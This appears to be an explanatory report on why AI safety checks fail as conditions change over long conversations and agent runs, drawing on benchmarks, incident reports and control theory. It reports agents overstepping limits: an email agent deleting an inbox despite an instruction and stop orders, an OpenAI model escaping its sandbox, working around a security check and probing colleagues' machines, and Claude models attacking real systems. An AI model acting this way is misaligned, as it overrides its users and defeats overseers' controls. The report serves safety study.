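*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores several models released in 2026 on behaviour that may encourage unhealthy attachment, such as flattering users, claiming to have feelings, presenting themselves as a substitute for human relationships or keeping a conversation going for no good reason. The benchmark is based on real conversations with ChatGPT. Its first part has 969 opening messages and 3,147 checks. The second has 229 conversations of two to five turns and 728 checks. Huang and colleagues keep the second part private so that developers cannot train on it.

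| Model | Checks violated in opening reply | Checks violated over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.6% | 47.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.7% | 55.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% | 64.7% |

The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 differ by less than four points at the start of a conversation but by 31 points over several turns, so testing only the start would badly underestimate the difference between them.

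The second column is higher for every model in the table, but replies don't necessarily get worse as a conversation continues. A check counts as violated if any reply in the conversation violates it, and the conversations average 2.4 replies. If each of GPT-6 Astra's replies had an independent 19.2% chance of a violation, about 40% of the checks would fail, but only 24% did. Of the models in the table, only Claude Opus 4.6 fails more checks than this calculation predicts, 65% against 58%. But the two parts contain different mixtures of checks, so even that gap is only weak evidence that replies get worse.

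Huang and colleagues measured change over time more directly, in a smaller experiment with older models. They continued 270 conversations for three more exchanges with a simulated user. In 45.9% of cases where the first reply passed a check, at least one later reply failed it. Across all cases where the first reply passed, the failure rate rose from 25.6% at the second reply to 31.5% at the fourth. Part of the jump from zero to 25.6% is due to luck, because some first replies passed in conversations where the model would often have failed. The later rise of six points is better evidence that conversations get worse, but it is much smaller than the effect Salmani and Lewis found with a persistent, harmful user.

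When the first reply violated a check, a later reply also did so in 82.4% of cases. Either the first violation made the later ones more likely, or the user's opening message tended to cause them all. Showing a model the same conversation with and without the faulty reply would help distinguish these explanations.

The benchmark's main multi-turn test cannot detect that kind of self-influence. Huang and colleagues kept ChatGPT's original replies in the earlier turns so that every model would get the same conversation, which means a model never has to continue from its own mistakes. Real chatbots do have to, as do AI agents on long tasks, whose mistakes can include changes to files as well as words.

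## What goes wrong when an AI agent's situation changes during a long task?

An agent changes its own surroundings as it works. If a user asks it to tidy a company's customer records over a weekend, it may have moved and renamed thousands of files by Sunday. Outside events can also create obstacles that the agent's instructions don't mention, such as when a search tool stops responding, a colleague edits a spreadsheet, or the agent's permission to open a database expires.

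The agent's state changes too, because a long run can produce more text than the context window can hold. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated security exercises in which Claude Opus 4.8 filled its window of a million tokens (words or parts of words) in 153 of 200 runs. Software for long tasks usually handles this by *compaction*, in which a model summarizes the work so far and the agent continues from the summary instead of the full text. In the example, the agent can follow Friday's instruction on Sunday only if the summary includes it or the software stores it elsewhere.

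### A lost instruction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". She said she then watched it "speedrun deleting" her inbox (Fortune, 2026). The agent had worked well on a small "toy" inbox, Yue explained in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction.

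The test on the toy inbox was a check done at frozen conditions. Suppose the context window holds 200,000 tokens and each email takes up 500, so the window fills after 400 emails. A test inbox of 50 emails uses an eighth of the window, so the agent could pass that test any number of times without triggering compaction.

Yue had never tested the agent on an inbox of that size, so this was partly a coverage failure. It was also a history failure, because the size caused the problem through its effect on the agent's state. Speed played no obvious part, since the window would fill after the same number of emails whether they arrived in an hour or over a month.

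Yue made this diagnosis herself and had doubts about it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later message from her saying she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files, but might have missed one. The lost instruction also can't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop three times in three minutes, because she gave those orders later. She reportedly had to shut it down on its host computer, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which describes the deletion of emails only as an attempt.

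### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes more fully what can go wrong on long runs. It discusses an internal model that can work by itself for very long periods and that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited use of the model inside the company and, by monitoring it, found unwanted behaviour that the existing evaluations had missed.

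Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox. This model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. In one internal evaluation, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions allowed it to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but under the contest's rules, results go on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's rules, and after an hour it found a weakness in the sandbox and published its method. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cited it.

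A short evaluation can easily miss this kind of failure, even if the model behaves the same way throughout a run. Suppose each attempt to get past a barrier has an independent 0.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is then about 3% in 30 attempts and about 95% in 3,000. The earlier models faced the same conflict between instructions and gave up on the GitHub posting, so tests of those models would have made the sandbox look stronger than it was.

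In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the problem it was working on. After a security check blocked its first attempt, the model kept trying and told the user that it was working around the check. OpenAI uses this case to show that each step can look acceptable alone even when nobody would approve the outcome of the whole sequence.

Many controls on AI assistants are a kind of frozen check because they examine each action without accounting for what the agent has already done. For example, an office agent with permission to spend up to £200 at a time could make forty purchases of £150. Every purchase would pass the check, but the total would be £6,000. The remedy is to keep a running total or, for harms that are harder to count, to review the whole run.

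OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. It does not say whether compaction caused this or whether the models gave less weight to instructions still in the context window. Either way, this is a history failure, because a fresh model given the same instruction would do better.

After these incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its safeguards. It turned the observed failures into new adversarial evaluations, and reports that improvements on these evaluations made the model safer in actual use. It also trained the model to remember instructions, which kept its behaviour acceptable for longer. A new monitor reviews the whole run as it develops and can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. Users can also inspect long sessions more easily.

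To test the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the missed cases began when a resource disappeared. The model then started exploring other machines without a good reason, including some that belonged to other employees, but it failed to get into the employees' machines.

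OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. OpenAI had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious and was still adjusting them to interrupt users less often.

These results are encouraging but hard to weigh, because OpenAI published no failure rates. The replays used situations that had already guided the repairs, and the model did not always attempt the same unwanted action the second time. OpenAI also changed the training, the monitoring and the users' controls together, so an outsider cannot tell which change helped most. The reported absence of serious incidents depends partly on the monitor's ability to detect them.

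### A false assumption about the test environment

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The incidents involved seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

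The runs were long, but the important condition never drifted. The connection was open throughout, and the testers had assumed otherwise. Anthropic acknowledges that it had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted limits. These failures came from gaps in what had been tested, so slower change could not have prevented them.

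In a similar incident, however, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had deliberately tested models with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the most serious run, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project while describing the project's maintainer as simulated. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

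Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI investigated whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5. They took the compaction summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements or clues that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model then continued from the edited summary in a simulation without internet access. When the researchers asked it directly, it needed about four additions to say more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But the additions did not lower its attack rate. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run.

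An explicit instruction not to attack had a much larger effect. When Järviniemi and colleagues added one to the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in only 3 of 25 runs, though that is still a high rate for an agent with the prohibition in its context. For this model, then, a summary that omits a prohibition may do more harm than one that omits a fact.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in simulations. In Anthropic's simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios and found a steeper fall. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for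 GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

Both trends are hard to interpret. The newer Claude models more often suspected that they were in an alignment test, which could explain their restraint. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network.

The AISI case also shows how compaction can pass on a mistake. In the original incident, the summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and things. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these words before running their experiments, and the attacks continued, so the wording cannot have been the only cause. Still, an agent that reads such a summary cannot see the evidence behind it.

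### Experiments on goal drift

*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal during a run. (Elsewhere in this report, "drift" means a change in operating conditions.) Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having a model manage a simulated investment fund, with each step representing three months of trading. The system prompt sets the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The available shares fall into two groups, one for each goal, so every purchase shows which goal the agent is serving.

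In the first experiment, news articles and emails from investors and employees pushed the agent towards the other goal for 30 steps, but never directly told it to change. The score was

drift = share of budget spent on the right shares without pressure − the same share under pressure.

If the agent spends 80% of its budget on the right shares without pressure and 60% with it, its drift score is 0.2. When the goal was stated plainly, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. When Arike and colleagues added that this was the agent's "one and only goal", drift fell significantly in every case. A human manager with the same brief might also respond to worried investors, so not all of the drift is clearly a failure.

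In the second experiment, the agent's overall goal was low emissions, but it had to pursue profit until the fund reached a set size and then switch back by itself. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases in 240 runs, even with profit phases of up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Its only sign of drift was a slight failure to sell old shares in the hardest conditions. Across the models, failing to sell shares that conflicted with the emissions goal was a bigger problem than buying more of them.

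Longer profit phases led to more drift, which could be because of the text's length or its content. To separate the two, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was then much lower, except that Claude 3.5 Haiku still failed to sell. They also ran a test that kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. The more random replies the context contained, the higher the drift score.

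They conclude that agents copy patterns from their own earlier behaviour, but they call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The test with nonsense replies shows copying but not the adoption of a rival goal, because an agent that copies nonsense cannot trade at all and automatically gets the maximum score. The filler experiment is better evidence, and it implies that a tester cannot reproduce the effects of a long run by padding a short one with irrelevant text.

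### Newer agents and inherited mistakes

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 30-step pressure test with newer models and a clearer prompt. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed no drift apart from minor fluctuations. Only the older GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

The researchers then had each newer model continue for ten more steps from the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Models that reason at length before answering did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. All the newer models had passed the same test from a fresh start, so this is a history failure. It could happen whenever one agent continues another's work. All the models inherited the same run,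 however, and a different run might have changed the ranking.

In a version with a planned change of goal, GPT-4o mini completed a first phase of 16 or 32 steps, then continued for ten more steps after it should have switched goals. Other models then took over with this history. After a 16-step first phase, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently reached a drift score of zero within ten steps of taking over, but after a 32-step first phase, only GPT-5.1 did.

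Part of the difference between the short and long versions may come from how the score is calculated. Menon and colleagues score the whole portfolio at each step, so if the agent has invested all its money, the score is the fraction held in the wrong shares. Many agents recognised the right goal and spent new money correctly, but didn't sell the shares they had inherited. Suppose the same sum arrives every quarter, share prices stay constant, and GPT-4o mini bought only the wrong shares. After 26 quarters of wrong purchases and ten of right ones, an agent that sells nothing scores 26/36, or 0.72. After 42 quarters of wrong purchases and ten of right ones, it scores 42/52, or 0.81, even though its behaviour is the same. This can't explain the result for Gemini, which sold everything it needed to in the short version but did not do so consistently in the long one.

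A short test of obedience to the system prompt did not reliably predict how models behaved in the long tests. Menon and colleagues gave agents a system prompt with one goal, followed immediately by a user message with the opposite goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, yet it was among the models most likely to inherit drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user message, but they performed better than Qwen3-235B in several of the long tests.

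The results also depend on the task. In a simulated emergency department, where the agent was told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suggest this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The pressure in this test was to treat the sickest patients first, so an agent that drifted from its instructions was arguably behaving better. Goal-drift scores measure how closely an agent follows its instructions, so they measure safety only when the instructions are safe.

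### Speed of change or length of run?

None of this evidence shows that the speed of a change mattered. Yue's two inboxes differed in size, OpenAI compared long runs with shorter ones, and the goal-drift experiments varied the length and content of the history.

Menon and colleagues tested the most abrupt change in another experiment. After the models had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change in the conversation. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Sonnet usually adapted. Without a run in which the goal changed gradually, the sudden change and the 15 steps of profit-seeking already in the context explain the failures equally well.

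The agents that failed to sell suggest how speed could matter. An agent that corrects its portfolio only with new money responds slowly, like the learners that need time to replace old examples. If it holds 26 quarters' worth of the wrong shares and the user wants half the portfolio in the right ones, it needs another 26 quarters to get there. It could keep up throughout if the user raised the target steadily from zero to one half over that period, but it would miss the target for more than six years if the user set it to one half immediately. That would be a rate failure, but it is only a calculation so far. To observe one, an experimenter would have to compare sudden and gradual changes of goal in runs of equal length, which neither Arike and colleagues nor Menon and colleagues did.

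## Do the control theorems apply to AI systems?

The counterexamples from control theory apply to AI safety checks as a matter of logic, but the rate bounds can't be applied yet because nobody has measured the quantities they depend on in a chatbot or an agent.

Suppose a developer argues that a chatbot is safe in use because it gave safe answers under every condition tested. If the argument relies only on the rule "safe at each condition, therefore safe while conditions change", Vinograd's disc is a counterexample, since it is stable at every fixed angle but unstable when it turns at certain speeds. One counterexample is enough to show that the rule needs another premise, even if the chatbot is nothing like a disc or an aircraft. That premise might be that conditions change slowly, or that the system carries nothing over from one condition to the next. The developer still has to support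 such a premise, but the disc is not evidence that the chatbot is unsafe.

### Systems that frozen tests cannot tell apart

More frozen tests cannot supply that support in general. *Comparing global input-output behavior of frozen-equivalent LPV state-space models* (Alkhoury, Petreczky and Mercère, 2017) studies pairs of linear models whose coefficients depend on a setting. Two models are *frozen-equivalent* if they produce the same output for every input whenever the setting stays constant. Their outputs can still differ when the setting changes, as with the two controllers that stored the same correction in different forms.

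For example, suppose a British firm owes money in euros. Each month it pays off half the debt and receives €100 of new bills, so the debt settles at €200. A euro ledger stores the debt in euros and converts the total at today's exchange rate. A pound ledger converts each bill on arrival and stores pounds. At any constant exchange rate, the two ledgers show the same debt. If the rate jumps from £0.80 to £1 per euro, the euro ledger goes from £160 to £200 immediately. The pound ledger still shows £160, then £180 a month later, then £190. If the rate instead rises by one penny a month for 20 months, the ledgers never differ by more than £4.

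Two AI agents could differ in the same way. One might keep the documents it has read and judge them under its present instructions, while the other keeps only the verdicts it reached under earlier instructions. Tests with constant instructions could give identical results for both.

Alkhoury and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap between two such models if both are stable in a strong sense. The limit is proportional to the size of the input and to how much the conversion between the models' stored numbers (the exchange rate in the example) changes from one step to the next. Changing the setting slowly enough can therefore make the gap as small as one likes. They also built a second model from data recorded at constant settings, much as an evaluator learns about a chatbot from frozen tests. The second model differed more from the original when the setting followed 0.3 + 0.1 sin(t/2)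 than when it followed the slower 0.3 + 0.1 sin(t/5).

To tell such systems apart, a tester has to move the setting or look at what each system stores.

### Matching the parts

A rate bound requires numbers. The slow-variation theorem uses the recovery speed λ, the number m that limits transient growth, and the speed at which the system's matrix changes. The closest counterparts in AI systems are these:

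| Control theory | Chatbot | Agent | Can testers measure it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The text in the context window | That text, plus notes, files and unfinished actions | Yes for the text; only partly for files and accounts outside a sandbox |
| Operating condition | New messages, the system prompt, the user's aims | The same, plus tools, permissions and other people's edits | They can record most of it but have no agreed scale for it |
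| Recovery speed λ | How fast the effect of a bad turn fades under constant conditions | How fast the effect of a mistake or a misleading file fades | For a few behaviours, in single experiments |
| Transient growth m | How much worse replies can get before they recover | How much worse actions can get before they recover | Not for the worst case |
| Drift rate | Change of subject or aim per turn | Change of tools, goals or files per step | Only through substitutes, such as the distance between embeddings |

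AI testers have a great advantage over aircraft engineers because they can copy the system's state. They can save a conversation at turn 30 and continue it in a thousand different ways, which nobody can do with an aircraft during a gust. With open-weight models, they can also measure parts of the internal state, such as the model's position along the Assistant Axis, but that position is only a small part of the whole. Lu and colleagues found that all their persona directions together explained 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats.

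Recovery speed is harder to measure. In the refusal experiment by Simhi and colleagues, the first reply's influence fell to 57% of its previous level with each turn, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.56 per turn. But this estimate comes from one behaviour on one set of questions, and memory may not be the only cause of the lasting influence.

A tester could estimate m by holding the condition constant, inserting one bad reply, and tracking the failure rate over the next few turns. But the theorem requires an upper limit on m for every possible disturbance, and a sample of disturbances gives only a lower limit, because an untested one may be worse. Even with good values of m and λ, a tester could not apply the bound, because the theorem limits how fast a particular matrix changes, and a language model has no known counterpart to that matrix.

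### When conditions react to the system

A chatbot's user responds to each reply, so the chatbot partly determines its own drift rate. For example, a cold reply to a distressed user may lead to a more desperate message. The slow-variation theorem still holds, because it requires only that the matrix change slowly enough along the path that actually occurs, whatever the cause. But a tester cannot know that path in advance without including the user's reactions in the test.

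*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses this kind of feedback for models whose predictions change what they predict. In one example, a bank charges higher interest to customers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose that 10% of a group would default at the ordinary rate, and that every percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point of real risk through higher interest. If the model predicts 10%, the default rate is 15%. After the bank retrains it, the model predicts 15% and the default rate rises to 17.5%. Further retraining brings both numbers towards 20%, where the prediction is correct. Half of the defaults at that point happen only because of the predictions, so an accurate model can still do harm.

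Perdomo and colleagues call such a resting point *performatively stable* and give a condition for reaching it. Let ε be the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model, β a limit on how sharply the slope of the model's error measure can change, and γ the smallest curvature of that measure. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, retraining converges, as in the loan example, where the factor is 0.5. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

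Retraining can also fail when people react abruptly. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less. Drivers who avoid every road with a forecast traffic jam would behave roughly this way. Each time the model is retrained, its prediction switches between 1 and 0, and this never settles. Each version fits its training data perfectly, so it would pass a frozen check on those data, but it is completely wrong as soon as people use it.

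Learning more cautiously can help. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any method with *sublinear regret* converges to performative stability. Sublinear regret means that the method's average loss comes to match that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The alternating model does not have sublinear regret, because always predicting one half would have given a quarter of its squared error.

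A test with a scripted user removes this feedback, so it misses any failure that depends on how the user reacts. Simulated users restore the feedback, though their reactions may differ from those of real people.

### Attempts to treat language models as dynamical systems

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, come closest to a rate bound for agents. They consider an agent that controls a machine and can adjust its own settings, switch strategies, call tools and revise its goals. Their theorem starts from the rate γ (unrelated to the curvature above) at which an energy-like quantity falls while everything else stays frozen. Each of the agent's powers uses up part of that rate, and the system is stable if

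γ > cost of adaptation + cost of goal changes + cost of delay + cost of switching.

Switching adds (ln ν)/τ to the total that counts against γ, where τ is the average dwell time and ν is the largest factor by which a switch can raise the energy-like quantity. An agent that adapts faster must therefore switch less often. In one simulation, γ was 0.609 and the total was 0.392, and the system settled. When the agent adapted and switched much faster, the total was 5.27 and the system diverged, although each of its two modes was stable alone.

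The simulated "agent" was a simple switching rule attached to a system whose state was two numbers, and the simulations used no language model. The value 0.609 also leaves out the delayed part of the simulated machine. With that part included and the delay set to zero, the slower mode recovers at only about 0.10 per second. The simulations therefore illustrate the theorem but do not confirm its numbers. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants may be hard to verify for language models, and they set the ambiguity of language to zero.

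The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes a more modest approach that treats a language model's error as an outside disturbance to the machine the model controls. If the error stays within a known limit, engineers can use standard theory to keep the machine's state within limits too, and a filter can block unsafe commands. This protects the machine only if someone can establish the limit on the error, and it doesn't show that the model itself will keep behaving safely.

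Other researchers fit equations to conversations. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, gave models a writing task with fixed rules, then asked for changes that increasingly conflicted with those rules. At each of eight turns, they measured how far a model's word probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1. This divergence, D, fluctuated around a steady level instead of growing. They then fitted

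change in D = a + bD

and interpreted a negative b as a restoring force that pulls the model back.

The fits do not establish such a force. If D were an independent random draw at every turn, a lower value would usually follow a high one. The expected slope would be −1, and the fit would explain half of the variation. Without reminders of the rules, the slopes for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B were −0.96 and −1.05, and both fits explained 49%. A negative slope also doesn't guarantee stability in a system that moves in steps. For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, the slope was −2.44, so the fitted equation overshoots its equilibrium by more each time. An eight-turn conversation contains only seven changes, so this is probably a poor fit and not a real instability. Dongre and colleagues call their own bound "illustrative rather than universal". A steady divergence also isn't necessarily safe, because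 a model could settle at a level where it often breaks its rules.

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, repeatedly fed a model's output back to it with the same instruction. The text settled around one meaning when the instruction was to paraphrase, but no stable region appeared when it was to negate. This dependence on the instruction matters because the slow-variation theorem requires a stable system at every frozen condition.

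AI systems can also settle in complicated ways. Ko and Geiping cite an experiment in which repeated paraphrasing ended in a cycle between two texts. They also cite Anthropic's finding that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other, moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols in more than 90% of conversations.

A separate line of work studies whether prompts can steer a model to a chosen output, a property engineers call *controllability*. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) adapts the definition to systems whose states are strings of words and change in discrete steps. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) reviews a proof that language models are controllable "in the space of meanings", but only under idealised assumptions. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a broader survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, covers topics from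 prompt design to models treated as state-space systems. Controllability is different from stability, and it can be a weakness because an attacker can also steer a controllable model.

### Objections to the comparison

Tacheny argues that the classical stability theorems assume conditions nobody can verify for language models, such as a limit on how much a small change in the input can change the output. Text changes in discrete steps, and a single "not" can reverse an instruction. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring instability by distances between embeddings, but this method needs a similar limit and excludes logic, arithmetic and computer code. Agents spend much of their time on code, where one wrong character can break a program.

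The theorems on dwell time and on systems that move in steps already allow jumps, so jumps are not a serious obstacle. The lack of an agreed way to measure the distance between conditions is more serious, because a limit on the rate of change has no meaning without a unit of change. An experimenter can still compare gradual and abrupt change without that unit, because leaving out the intermediate steps of a change makes it more abrupt by any reasonable measure.

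A chatbot's weights stay the same throughout a conversation, but the text it receives changes, much as an aircraft's wings stay the same during a climb while the changing air alters its equations of motion. Apart from randomness, the chatbot's next reply depends only on that text, so speed can matter only through its effect on the text. A tester who pasted the whole transcript into a new session should therefore see the same failure equally often. In that sense, every failure caused by rapid change is also a failure on a transcript that nobody tested. Nobody can test every transcript, but if abrupt changes turn out to be dangerous, testers will know to start with transcripts that contain them.

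Users may also deliberately change the conditions to cause harm. The theorem of Shamma and Athans covers every path that obeys its speed limit, including one that an attacker chooses after seeing each response. Chatbot users obey no such limit, and because their messages become part of the model's state, an attacker can disturb the state and change the condition at the same time. Protection at any speed would require something like m = 1 or a shared Lyapunov function. Nobody has shown that a language model meets this requirement, which roughly means that no message can ever move the model further from safe behaviour, even briefly.

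Critics can also object, correctly, that most documented failures are coverage or history failures. A theorem about speed would not have protected Summer Yue's inbox or closed the internet connection in Anthropic's exercises. But even the survival study of long conversations did not isolate speed, so we can't tell from existing records whether rate failures are rare or testers have not looked for them.

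Finally, the bounds may be too strict to use. Shamma and Athans's limit for Vinograd's disc was about 46 times too low, even though every number was known exactly. With rough estimates of m and λ, a similar bound for a chatbot would probably rule out ordinary conversation. The theorem's relationships may be more useful than its numbers. They suggest that models with slow recovery and large transient growth are the most vulnerable to fast change, so testers could examine those models first. This is still a hypothesis for language models.

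### An experiment that isolates speed

An experimenter can adapt the earlier comparison of a fresh start, slow change and fast change to a chatbot. Suppose the conversation starts with cooking, ends with medication, and covers ten subjects in between, such as diet and food supplements. The experimenter writes a safety question that fits every subject and has a clear right answer.

- **Fresh start:** the experimenter opens a new conversation at each of the twelve subjects and asks the safety question.
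- **Slow change:** the conversation spends five turns on cooking, one on each subject in between, and five on medication.
- **Fast change:** the conversation spends ten turns on cooking and then ten on medication.

The slow and fast conversations both have 20 turns, the same amount of text, and the same average position between cooking and medication. After every turn, the experimenter copies the conversation and asks the safety question only in the copy, so it never enters the history. The user's messages should be fixed at first, because a user who reacts could change the planned speed. Simulated users can then show whether feedback alters the result.

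| Fresh start | Slow change | Fast change | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes or fails | Passes or fails | Coverage |
| Passes | Fails | Fails | History |
| Passes | Passes | Fails | Rate |
| Passes | Fails | Passes | History built up on the gradual route, or a danger limited to slower speeds |
| Passes | Passes | Passes | No failure found at these speeds |

The fourth pattern could appear if a model refuses a sudden harmful request but gives in when a user works up to it in small steps. The experiment should also include several speeds between the slow and fast versions, in case the model fails only within a certain range of speeds, as Vinograd's disc does.

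The fast conversation still differs from the slow one in that it leaves out the subjects in between. To check whether this matters, the experimenter can repeat the slow conversation with its messages in scrambled order, which makes the changes more abrupt but keeps the content the same. If failures rise in both the fast and the scrambled versions, speed becomes a more convincing explanation. Testing many pairs of subjects, in both directions, would guard against a result that depends on medication or cooking.

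Chatbot replies vary by chance, so the experimenter has to measure how often the chatbot passes or fails. To distinguish a failure rate of 2% after slow change from 6% after fast change, the experimenter would need about 370 conversations of each kind, using the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing an agent requires the same design, but the experimenter must also restore its files, notes and tools before every run.

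## How can safety checks allow for moving conditions?

Nobody can yet calculate a rate bound for a chatbot or an agent, but developers can allow for drift in other ways. They can change conditions during a test, repeat the test before its result goes out of date, watch for changes during use, or slow the changes down.

### Moving the conditions during a test

Recordings of real use are a good basis for such tests because they contain sequences that a test writer might never think of, such as a user abandoning a task halfway and returning to it an hour later. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety measures, describes one such test. Before employees may use a new model outside its sandbox, OpenAI replays working sessions from Codex, its coding assistant, and measures how the model tends to behave. However, a recording contains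 only the results of the old model's actions. If the new model runs a different command, the tester has to simulate the result, and the rest of the session depends on that simulation.

Recordings also show how fast conditions change. A developer can count the steps between changes of goal, tool or permission, then test at typical speeds, at the fastest recorded speed and at several speeds in between. The runs should be equally long, as in the cooking and medication experiment.

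Testers may overlook changes in computing load. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, point out that a system close to its resource limit may cut its context short, search fewer documents or switch off a component that checks its answers. A system that passed its tests at a quiet hour can therefore work differently at a busy one, even if its users and the model's weights stay the same. Testers can account for this by raising the load partway through a run.

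The pass criterion should cover whole tasks. Suppose an agent takes 400 steps per task, and the developer accepts a harmful action in at most 1% of tasks. If steps were independent, the failure rate per step would have to be below 1 in 40,000, and a tester would need about 120,000 steps without a harmful action to be 95% confident of that. Running 299 complete tasks without a harmful action gives the same confidence that the agent meets the 1% limit. This also takes about 120,000 steps, and it includes the effects of everything the agent carries from one step to the next.

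A developer who wants this confidence at each of five speeds needs 1,495 clean runs, and these still cover only the routes in the test. Testers can learn more from each run by also recording how far behaviour departs from what they want and how soon it recovers. An agent that tries an expired permission once and then stops is much safer than one that keeps trying for 50 steps, although both break the same rule.

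### How often to check again

Suppose a system's behaviour stays acceptable while conditions remain within a distance M of those at the last check, and conditions move at a rate of at most r. If the developer starts a check every T weeks, and needs D weeks to finish it and act on the result, each result has to last for T + D weeks. Conditions can move by r(T + D) in that time, so the developer needs

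T + D < M/r.

For example, a hospital's alert model might stay accurate until 10% of its patients have a new illness. In an ordinary winter, that share grows by at most half a percentage point a week, so M/r is 20 weeks. If the hospital needs four weeks to collect cases, test the model and install a correction, it must start checks less than 16 weeks apart.

In an epidemic, the share might grow by 4 points a week. M/r is then 2.5 weeks, shorter than the four-week delay, so even continuous checking would not be enough. The hospital has to react faster, prepare the model for such patients in advance (which increases M), or stop relying on the model for a while. Michigan's hospital faced a similar problem with its sepsis alerts in 2020.

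Neither M nor r is easy to establish. Tests at a few conditions cannot rule out an unsafe condition between them, and a system may tolerate a much larger change in one direction than in another. An r estimated from past data may be too low for the next crisis. The formula also assumes that behaviour depends only on present conditions, so it does not cover history failures or failures caused by the speed of the change itself.

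A sudden jump in conditions can exceed M even if the last check was recent. Developers can anticipate some jumps, such as a new tool or a new version of the model, and can check again before each one even if no check is due.

### When the model itself changes

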